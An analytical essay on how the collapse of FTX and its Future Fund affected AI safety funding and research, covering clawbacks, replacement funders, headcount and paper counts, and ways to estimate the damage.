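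Prizes were a cheaper way to interest researchers in safety topics. Regrantors provided $50,000 for a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to detect neural networks that suddenly change their behaviour under hidden conditions. Another $30,000 went to prizes for papers on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) at a computer vision conference. The organisers favoured papers relevant to long-term threats. Prizes can draw in people who would not apply for a safety grant, but some winners may have been doing the same work already.

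The link between money and output is clearer at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey on when AI would exceed human performance, and to analyse and publish the results. AI Impacts ran the new survey in summer 2022 and got 738 responses. The first survey was widely cited, so another donor might well have paid for the second.

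The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran ML Safety Scholars, a course in machine learning and AI safety mostly for undergraduates. The center seems to have received about $6.5 million from FTX in total, judging by the sum that FTX later tried to recover (Nover, *Hard Numbers*). *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, by the project manager, Woodside, reports more than 450 applicants, just over 100 admissions, 63 graduates and 41 dropouts.

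Much of the material was free online, so the grant mainly paid for students' time and for teaching assistants. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend. Woodside estimated that more than 30 motivated students could not otherwise have done the course, so FTX paid at most about $16,000 for each of them. But five graduates said the stipend was their main reason for taking part, and Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and thought the money had probably made the problem worse.

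After the course, 44 of the 63 graduates said they considered AI safety a more important problem than before, and one considered it less important. The survey excluded students who dropped out, and it measured opinions at the end of the summer. A better test would compare the later careers of students who were narrowly admitted with those of students who narrowly missed a place.

A list of grants can be a misleading guide to what FTX added. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022 and had not spent most of it when the exchange failed. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explained that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and returned it in 2024, apart from legal and administrative expenses. The grant list would therefore suggest that FTX funded $1.25 million of alignment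 research at ARC, when its final contribution was close to zero. ARC acknowledged that deciding whether to return the money was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

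## What happened to grantees and other funders after the fund collapsed?

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they apologised for "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". There seems to be no public list of these grants or their amounts.

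The best-documented loss is Korbinian Kettnaker's, whom Reuters interviewed for Howcroft's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He was relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived when FTX failed, and his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

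This case fits the NIH studies, in which junior researchers with a single source of money were also the most exposed. But it is only one case, and it is unclear whether the thesis would have counted as AI safety research. Howcroft used the fund's announcements to count at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. These figures cover every subject the fund supported, and they measure the amounts awarded rather than the amounts left unpaid.

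Lightcone Infrastructure has been unusually open about its finances. Its November 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, describes a fall in annual spending from about $8 million to $3 million. FTX's failure probably explains only part of this. Lightcone had been renovating a hotel for about $6 million, a cost that would have ended anyway, and it lost Open Philanthropy's support because of the main donor's concerns about reputation.

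Few cases are documented, partly because grantees had reason to keep quiet. When Open Philanthropy's legal team posted news of the bankruptcy in 2024, it urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. Most of the known cases come from people willing to talk to a reporter and organisations that had to explain themselves to donors, so grantees who quietly found another job or funder are missing.

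### Clawbacks

Grantees who had already received their money could be asked to return it. A bankruptcy estate has to collect what it can for creditors, who in this case included the exchange's customers. The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) noted that the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's.

*Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, explains two ways the estate could demand money back under American law. It could seek payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy (from about 11 August 2022). It could also go back two years if it argued that FTX had made the payments to keep the money from its creditors. These claims are harder to prove and less common, but the estate can bring them against a recipient that did nothing wrong. The $32 million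 estimate counts AI safety grants only up to 1 August, so the 90-day rule would have covered only those that FTX paid on or after about 11 August. The rest, especially the larger grants, were exposed to the two-year rule.

The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They contacted over 300 nonprofits that had together received more than $200 million. By March 2024, they had collected roughly a third of that money (about $70 million) from about a sixth of the nonprofits (over 50) without litigation. The totals cover all kinds of charities, and the FTX Examiner did not break them down by cause.

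One settlement probably accounts for more than a third of the $70 million. Effective Ventures was then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American arms had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The settlement left out smaller sums from earlier years. Some of the money may have come from other donors who had agreed to this use, and Effective Ventures could assure new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate. It also announced that each of its projects would become an independent organisation over the next one to two years.

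In October 2023, the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena to the Center for AI Safety about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate first sought details of the payments and any contracts behind them. Such a subpoena doesn't demand repayment, though it can lead to a demand for it.

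Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote that it had received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. Every lawyer he consulted advised him to wait before answering the FTX estate's letters, which he later thought was a mistake. Lightcone then offered about $700,000, more than it had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued for about $5 million. That claim included a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid on Lightcone's behalf, which Habryka said Lightcone had never owned.

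Lightcone returned around half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees, so each dollar from FTX was worth about 35 cents to it. The original grants were gone by the time of the repayment, which meant that other donors were paying for work Lightcone had done in 2022. Open Philanthropy had declined to give money for a settlement. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped to provide $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. He expected to halve his later gifts to Lightcone until he had withheld a total of $1.29 million.

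### How legal risk froze grants

The possibility of a clawback can stop research before anyone demands the money back. *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money*, a forum post from November 2022, advised grantees not to spend FTX money, if they could reasonably avoid it, until the legal position was clearer. This was sensible advice for an individual. A student who spends a $50,000 grant on rent and tuition and then loses a clawback case owes $50,000 they probably don't have. Even a small chance of that is a reason to leave the money in the bank, where it funds no research.

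Nobody could say how long the wait would be, though Open Philanthropy's counsel expected the legal process to take years. In April 2023 a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and that many would "sit tight". The FTX Examiner did not report until May 2024 that the estate's lawyers thought the smallest donations were not worth the cost of pursuing. It was still unclear what counted as small, because Open Philanthropy knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

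The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that after November 2024 most recipients should be safe, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that a six-year limit might apply there. Another commenter waited until the deadline had passed, then donated the full amount of the grant to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, and to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The estate recovered nothing from that grant, but the money still went to a different cause from the one the Future Fund had chosen.

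A larger funder could have reduced the problem by promising to cover clawbacks. A reader suggested this to Open Philanthropy in November 2022, but its staff did not expect to offer such a guarantee. Another reader pointed out that a guarantee could lead the estate to pursue claims it would otherwise have dropped. Most students have too little money to be worth suing unless a wealthy funder has promised to pay.

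### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new funding bar

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had no money in FTX. But FTX's failure left many projects looking for a new funder, and Open Philanthropy was the obvious place to apply. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in its longtermist giving, which aimed to improve the long-run future and covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It honoured existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, mostly where the case was strong.

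The pause lasted more than a month and ended around the turn of the year. Funding gaps of more than 30 days led to job losses among junior staff in American biomedical laboratories, but Open Philanthropy had promised its core grantees any money they needed to avoid costly disruption. The pause was probably harder on new applicants.

Open Philanthropy used the pause to work out how selective it had to be. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, by Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, describes the method. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months. If Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose was supposed to rank higher. The leaders used rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. They split some grants into parts, since the first $1 million for a project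 may do much more good than the next. Karnofsky then merged the lists. The exercise also included some grants by FTX's funders.

Once such a list exists, any total budget implies a funding bar: one goes down the ranking until the money runs out. To choose the budget, Open Philanthropy estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns a yearly return of r after inflation and has to last T years, constant spending as a share of the initial capital is:

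yearly share = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

At a 5% return, this gives about 8% a year for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years, which matches Karnofsky's figures. The choice between 20 and 50 years therefore changed the budget only moderately. Open Philanthropy also assumed that longtermist work would get 30 to 50% of its money.

It then divided the ranked grants into tiers. Grantmakers would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the longtermist money from the previous 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate. These percentages cover only Open Philanthropy's own grants, not the FTX grants in the ranking. They also combine all three longtermist areas, so the share for AI safety alone could be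 quite different.

Karnofsky called the exercise messy and did not think the other 45% of past grants had been bad. He had not seen estimates of value per dollar that he trusted enough to set the bar, so the bar depended on how much money was available and how many good projects there were to fund.

Open Philanthropy could raise its bar for grants without spending less. Suppose it had spent $100 million, and only $55 million of those grants would pass the new bar. If it still had $100 million to spend, it could give the other $45 million to better-ranked projects it had not been funding, including some that FTX's collapse had left without funding. Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to be "flat or up" because so many good projects now had no funder. He also expected to discontinue more existing grants than usual, but to give the recipients time to plan.

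### Meta's share price

Besides the collapse of FTX, a fall in Open Philanthropy's available assets contributed to the higher bar. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell sharply in 2022. Open Philanthropy pointed out that Meta shares were a smaller part of its donors' portfolio than some people assumed, but Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets had lost almost half their value over the year.

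Market losses had already changed Open Philanthropy's plans before FTX failed. It had intended to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2022, but cut back midway through the year and gave $350 million. Its longtermist giving was less sensitive to the markets at that point because, Berger says, a shortage of good projects had historically limited it more than a shortage of money. With assets down and more projects applying, money became the tighter limit. The growth of the longtermist community also contributed, and would have brought in more applications even if FTX had survived.

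We can't tell how much each cause contributed, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the bar it would have set with FTX still in business, or with Meta's shares at their old price. Karnofsky's single estimate implies that about 45% of past grantmaking, by dollars, would have missed the new bar. That figure combines all three causes, so FTX's failure alone probably accounts for much less.

### Rescue grants

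In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees in its longtermist areas. They could apply if FTX had not paid them in full, or if they had the money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy judged them by the same rising standard as other applicants, although it promised to consider the benefits of stability. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

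One of the grants gave Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years to study how well neural networks generalise to data unlike their training examples. Open Philanthropy filed this under AI risk, so it is a fairly clear case of one funder taking over from another. Open Philanthropy also gave individuals a total of $753,162 for career transitions. That money helped people whose grants had disappeared, but a career transition often means that the original project has ended. These sums don't cover the whole rescue, because grants to organisations appear on other pages.

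### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund was the natural alternative for people who had wanted small grants, but it also raised its bar at the end of 2022. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund managers' report on 16 months of grantmaking, estimates that 28% of the fund's grants from earlier in 2022 would have missed the new bar. This is lower than Open Philanthropy's 45%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Open Philanthropy measured dollars, the Long-Term Future Fund seems to have counted grants, and each used its own ratings.

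Even with the new bar, the fund didn't have enough money for every grant that qualified. Monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar on hold. If the new applications were about as good as the grants from early 2022, only 43% (0.72 × 0.6) of projects that would once have won a grant could get one immediately.

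Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, wrote that the fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, including a contribution to running costs. It expected $700,000 from individual donors. Under a new arrangement, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 they gave, bringing the total to $2.1 million. The fund still needed another $4.1 million.

The matching arrangement had made the fund's income less certain. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 to 45% of the fund's money in 2022 through fixed grants. The match replaced these grants, partly because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. Linch attributed much of the fall in donations to the FTX crash, which had also left other organisations competing for the same donors, and some of it to falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

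Many of the applicants waiting for money in 2023 had probably never received any from FTX. Habryka, also a manager of the fund, mentioned many participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, who wanted to continue their projects. He thought their applications were better than usual and could not wait. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects in one batch, many more than the fund could afford.

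Pay also came under some pressure. Habryka, a fund manager, usually set stipends about 30% below what a researcher could earn in industry. After the collapse, he wondered in Bergal and colleagues whether the field should accept much lower stipends and lose some talented people so that it could better survive funding shocks. He was undecided, and his doubts do not show that pay actually fell.

By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, although it could still have made good use of more. The shortage was therefore worst about eight months after FTX failed, and it eased within a few months.

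### How much did other funders replace?

The losses were of several kinds, and only some of them were losses of money that anyone had held.

| Situation | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| FTX paid, and the recipient returned the money | Effective Ventures, ARC, part of Lightcone's grants | Actual money, sometimes after the recipient had spent it |
| FTX paid, but the recipient was afraid to spend | Small grantees before November 2024 | Use of the money for up to two years |
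| FTX promised but did not pay | Kettnaker | Money the recipient had planned to live or work on |
| FTX might have given more in later years | Organisations that had expanded in 2022 | An expectation |

If AI safety groups returned money at the same rate as all the nonprofits the estate contacted, about 35%, they gave back roughly $11 million of the estimated $32 million. The true figure could be lower because many AI safety grants were too small for the estate to pursue, or higher because it pursued large recipients first and several million-dollar grants made up much of the total. Grants that were promised but never paid would add to the loss, but nobody has published their total.

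AI safety lost more in expected future funding. If a third of the Future Fund's minimum yearly target had gone to AI safety, the field would have received about $33 million in 2023, and at the pace of early 2022 it would have received about twice as much. Some organisations had planned for funding on that scale. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, for example, although it never gave money directly for the hotel. But FTX had been giving away money that it owed to customers, so the grants could not realistically have continued for long. The loss mattered mainly because people had already hired and built in the expectation of more money.

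Other funders might have funded roughly 40 to 70% of the $33 million, or $13 million to $23 million. That is the share that would have met Open Philanthropy's new bar if the Future Fund's projects were about as good as Open Philanthropy's own past grants. The estimate is generous, because the Future Fund had deliberately tried unusual projects and some of its grantees would not have applied elsewhere.

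For the field as a whole, the replacement was smaller. When Open Philanthropy took on a former FTX grantee within a fixed budget, another project lost the money. Open Philanthropy could make up for FTX only by spending more in total than it otherwise would have. Berger expected its giving across all causes to grow from over $650 million in 2022 to over $700 million in 2023. But Open Philanthropy had previously aimed to triple its 2021 giving of roughly $400 million by 2025, and it no longer had a definite goal for that year. Its giving was therefore growing more slowly than it had planned, so the growth was probably not a response to FTX's failure.

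Comparing groups that had FTX money with groups that did not would understate the damage, because the collapse also harmed those without it. Both now had to meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar, and new researchers who had never dealt with FTX found the Long-Term Future Fund short of money.

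## Did AI safety research as a whole shrink after November 2022?

The main counts of people, organisations and papers in AI safety were all higher in 2025 than in 2022. The FTX collapse may still have done harm, because the field might have grown faster without it, and the counts are too rough to show the loss of a few dozen researchers.

### Counting people

The main headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. Shortly before FTX failed, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) listed organisations and used staff pages, LinkedIn, author lists and answers from employees to estimate how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. It estimated a total of 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance, policy and similar work, which McAleese rounded up to 300 and 100. The plausible range for the combined total was 140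 to 761.

Three years after the previous count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. Because there was no count in between, the two would miss a fall in 2023 that had reversed by 2025.

Some of the growth in non-technical work comes from a change in how people were counted. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge went from 4 people in the 2022 list to 25 in the 2025 list, and one of its researchers commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on relevant topics. The 2025 list includes 294 people at non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022, more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted in 2022.

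The technical figures are more consistent, but they still imply different growth rates. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years means yearly growth of (600 / 300)^(1/3) − 1, or 26%. McAleese's own fitted curve gives 21%.

| Basis | Period | Technical staff | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two published estimates, rounded | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |
| The same estimates, unrounded | 2022–2025 | 277 to 604 | 30% |
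| The 2025 list alone, using founding and closing dates | 2022–2025 | 386 to 604 | 16% |
| Curve fitted to the 2025 list | 2010–2025 | | 21% |
| Curve fitted to the 2022 list | 2000–2022 | | 28% |

The 21% curve covers a much longer period and is calculated as if each organisation had always had its current staff. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early figures too high and the curve too flat. In 2022 McAleese had assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero to its current size, which gives lower early figures and faster growth. The new assumption and the addition of some organisations raised the estimate for 2016 from under 50 people to 108. McAleese agreed with a reader that the revised figures for those years were too high.

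The 2025 count of 604 technical FTEs was 120 above the 484 that the old model predicted from the trend before the collapse, but omissions from the first list may explain the whole gap. About 140 of the 604 work at organisations that already existed in 2022 but had no row of their own in that list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, although the list may have included a few of these people under "Other".

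The "Other" row counted 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, the people most likely to live on small grants. The 2025 list has no matching row, so the later series leaves out much of the group that the FTX collapse put most at risk.

Using current staff numbers for past years also hides temporary cuts. A laboratory that lost half its people in 2023 and replaced them by 2025 would appear to have stayed the same size. The list has only three closures, all in 2024, and it can easily miss organisations that closed earlier and no longer have a website. The FTX grantee Ought, which wound down most of its work in 2023, appears in neither list.

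Readers pointed out further gaps in McAleese's list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10, and thought the list missed many academics and Chinese groups. McAleese suspected, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations.

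### Counting new organisations

Founding dates avoid the problem of guessing past staff numbers. The 2025 lists give the following totals.

| Year of founding | Technical organisations | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

The number of new technical organisations fell from 14 to 10 in the year when one would expect a fall, but the drop is well within chance. If new organisations appear independently at a steady rate, the difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about √(14 + 10), or 5.

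Some of the founding dates also reflect reorganisations. METR, which tests what AI models can do, appears as a new organisation in 2023 but began as a team inside ARC. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, appears among the non-technical organisations, with a founding date of 2024.

The non-technical column shows no dip, and much of its growth did not depend on donors. Of the 184 people at non-technical organisations that started in 2023 or 2024, 85 work at the British and American institutes or the European AI Office, which helps to enforce the European Union's AI law.

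### Counting papers

Paper counts are available for every year, so they are better suited to finding a break in the trend. Their weakness is that they depend on how AI safety research is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories.

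ETO uses a broad definition of AI safety and a trained model to find articles that fit it. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, with yearly output up 312% over the period and an especially big jump in 2023. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022. Both figures equal growth of about 33% a year. But the topics include algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, which attracted many researchers who had no connection to FTX.

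Two newer studies use narrower definitions and have a language model classify papers by title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers the three largest machine learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 26 (0.7%) |
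| 2021 | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | 31 (0.7%) |
| 2022 | | 48 (1.0%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |

Neither series falls after 2022. Output at the three conferences doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. Growth was also fast before ChatGPT. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) found fewer than 20 alignment articles in 2017 and over 400 in 2022, counting preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion.

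Estimates of the field's growth depend heavily on which papers are counted. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in papers from leading conferences and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Their count grew a little more than threefold, while the three-conference series grew fifteenfold over the same years. The keywords in *Brainrot* covered hate speech and factual errors, which were already popular topics in 2022. Silva and Oduro compared their own classification with another that covered overlapping conferences, and found that they had counted only 27% of the other's safety papers as safety.

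National figures are no better as a test of the FTX effect. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while British output rose by 119% and Chinese output by 365%. These figures don't show that FTX's collapse caused the slower American growth, even though its best-known grantees were American, because the period begins three years before the collapse and the United States started from a much larger base than China.

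A more basic problem is that most conference papers come from people who never relied on the field's donors, so a severe loss among grant-funded researchers could be invisible in the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could link only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers to a known safety organisation or funder. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10. The linked share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

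### Did the topics change?

A loss of donors might have changed what people studied, even if total output kept growing. In the ten-conference data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 18% to under 1% over the same period.

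The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from 6 (18% of 34) to about 8 (0.6% of 1,282). The topic lost share only because everything else grew so much. That loss of share looks like what losing a donor might cause, since companies have little commercial reason to fund the topic. Conference counts also leave out forums, where researchers in this area publish much of their work.

The two conference studies disagree on which way interpretability moved. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put robustness work on narrow vision models in a separate category, so interpretability dominates their early years. Because the shift depends on how one classifies the vision papers, it is weak evidence about the effects of FTX's collapse.

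Timing is a further difficulty. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that money and research attention tend to trail one another by years, so any change of direction the collapse caused might not have appeared until 2024 or later, when many other things had also changed.

### How large a loss could the counts detect?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Calculating it for the FTX collapse requires converting the money into a number of full-time workers. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per FTE-year, $32 million pays for about 107 FTE-years. Spread over two years, that is about 53 full-time workers, or 13% of a field of 400.

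The estimate of $300,000 per person is uncertain. It assumes that total spending is twice a salary of $150,000, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts total spending at 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. Those ratios give a cost of $240,000 to $495,000 per person, which would mean between 32 and 67 people, rather than 53. Students and independent researchers cost much less, so the number of people affected could be higher.

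The calculation also treats the whole $32 million as lost. If recipients returned about $11 million and kept the rest, the loss is equivalent to 18 people. Adding the grants that FTX would have made in later years, and subtracting what other funders replaced, brings the figure back up to between 33 and 66. A loss of 13% is therefore a reasonable size to test for.

The headcounts are much less precise than that. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) describes an estimate for 80,000 Hours of 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The estimate combined three methods, which put the number of technical researchers at 196, 267 and 580. This is the best-known headcount, and its published figure had been 300 until 19 December 2022, about five weeks after the bankruptcy. Hilton attributed the increase of 100, nearly twice the loss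 in question, to a better estimate rather than real growth.

Suppose there were two independent counts of this quality, one from before the collapse and one from after it. On a logarithmic scale, an interval from 200 to 1,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 0.49 × √2 = 0.69. A 13% loss is a change of only −0.14 on that scale. The chance of a statistically significant result would be about 5.5%, compared with 5% if the field's size had not changed. The field would have had to shrink by 86% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

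This is too pessimistic if the same person makes both counts in the same way, because many of the errors would cancel. To give an 80% chance of detecting a 13% loss, the measured change must be accurate to about 5% (0.14 / 2.8), or 20 people in a field of 400. The disagreement over the Center for Human-Compatible AI alone was 8 people.

Even with a perfect headcount, we could not tell how many people the field lost because of the collapse, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Estimates of its annual growth from 2022 to 2025 range from 16% to 30%. Starting from 400 people, the field would reach 464 after a year at the low rate and 520 at the high rate, and that difference of 56 people is as large as the loss we are trying to detect.

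A loss of this size would not be visible in paper counts either. If a quarter of the 101 safety papers at the three conferences in 2023 came from the field's own organisations and grantees, a 13% loss among those would remove three or four papers. Random variation in a count of 101 is about 10 in either direction, and the count actually rose by 53 from 2022.

### ChatGPT as a confounder

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any field-wide change from that month on combines the two:

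observed change from trend = effect of FTX's collapse + effect of ChatGPT

A single data series can't separate the effects of ChatGPT and the collapse. If the field ended up 10% above its earlier trend, ChatGPT might have added 10% and the collapse nothing, or ChatGPT might have added 23% and the collapse taken away 13%.

More frequent data would not separate the two events. *Return of the solo author* (2026) fits separate trends to the monthly share of single-author papers before and after ChatGPT's release, and finds that a long decline slowed or reversed. The same method applied to AI safety would find one break in November 2022 and could not assign it to either event. Publication delays also blur the date, since researchers had written most early 2023 papers before ChatGPT came out.

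ChatGPT greatly influenced research. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted about 900 papers on generative AI at leading conferences in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025, when they made up half of all papers at those conferences. ChatGPT's release also seems to have changed who worked together. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare papers on language models with other papers, and found that computer scientists working on language models collaborated across a wider mix of institutions and departments after the release. Many of the new safety papers are about chat models, and some of their writers would probably have entered the field whatever happened to FTX.

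New money also followed. Besides the £100 million from the British government, the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million a year on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, with a quarter of the total from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a $10 million fund, and that December OpenAI announced $10 million in outside grants. These announcements total several times the $32 million from FTX, but little of the money was available in the first months after the collapse, when grantees needed it most.

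The bias probably understates the collapse's harm to the field as a whole, but it could overstate the harm to nonprofits. AI companies expanded after ChatGPT and hired safety researchers, so staff who left a nonprofit in 2023 may have left for a better offer rather than because a grant fell through.

### Comparing FTX-funded groups with others

A better test would compare AI safety organisations that depended on FTX with others that did not. ChatGPT affected both, so its effect would largely cancel out. Organisations depended on FTX to different degrees, and one can use this instead of dividing them into two camps:

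growth in staff = a + b × (FTX's share of the 2022 budget) + error

Here a is the growth of an organisation with no FTX money, and b is the change in growth as the FTX share goes from zero to 100%.

McAleese's two lists allow a crude version of this comparison. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC all received large FTX grants, and their combined technical staff fell 21%, from 24 in 2022 to 19 in 2025. Technical staff at the other 17 organisations on both lists grew 19%, from 171 to 204. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is −40 percentage points.

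That estimate becomes positive if one counts METR, with its 31 people, as part of ARC, because the FTX-funded group then more than doubles in size. The comparison group is unsound too, because three quarters of its growth came from Anthropic, in which FTX had invested $500 million. ARC also returned its grant and did not need the money.

A proper analysis would need each organisation's budget, the amounts FTX had paid and promised, and yearly staff numbers from about 2019. Tax returns and archived staff pages could supply much of this for American nonprofits. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* mentions more than 70 AI-related organisations that FTX had funded or promised to fund, but these include companies and groups that do no safety research.

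The advantage is that the loss is concentrated in fewer organisations. If FTX-funded groups employed 150 of the field's 400 people and suffered the entire loss of 53, their staff fell by 35%. If the study compared 35 FTX-funded organisations with 35 others, and their growth varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a logarithmic scale (an assumption, though some groups in McAleese's lists closed and one grew sevenfold), it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a third. The study is therefore just about feasible, but it would probably miss a smaller loss.

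Several biases would remain. FTX favoured groups that wanted to expand quickly. Without the collapse, they might have kept growing faster than others, which would hide the damage, or they might have overextended and had to shrink anyway. Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar also hurt the comparison groups, which would hide some of the damage. Organisations that closed have to stay in the sample, but they are the hardest to trace.

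The effect of ChatGPT's release would cancel out only if it helped both groups equally. In AI safety, a group working on language models probably gained more from the new interest than one working on abstract theory. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares authors from institutions in different language settings before and after the release. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the paper does not treat the result as the effect of using it.

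### Comparing AI grantees with biosecurity grantees

The Future Fund's biosecurity grantees can help separate the effect of losing the funder from the effect of ChatGPT. They lost their funding on the same day as the AI safety grantees, but ChatGPT brought much less new money and attention to their field. The group is large enough to be a useful comparison because the fund had awarded more for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe than for AI.

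However, comparing the two sets of grantees directly would mostly measure the benefit of working on AI after ChatGPT, because both sets lost their funder and that effect cancels out. Estimating the damage from FTX's collapse requires comparing biosecurity grantees with biosecurity groups that had no FTX money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two years staff grew by 10% at FTX's AI grantees, fell by 20% at its biosecurity grantees and grew by 5% at other biosecurity groups. Comparing the two sets of biosecurity groups, the effect of losing FTX's funding is −20 − 5 = −25 percentage points. Comparing FTX's AI and biosecurity grantees, the benefit of being in AI is 10 − (−20) = 30 points. Anyone who looked only at the AI grantees would see growth and conclude that the collapse had done no harm.

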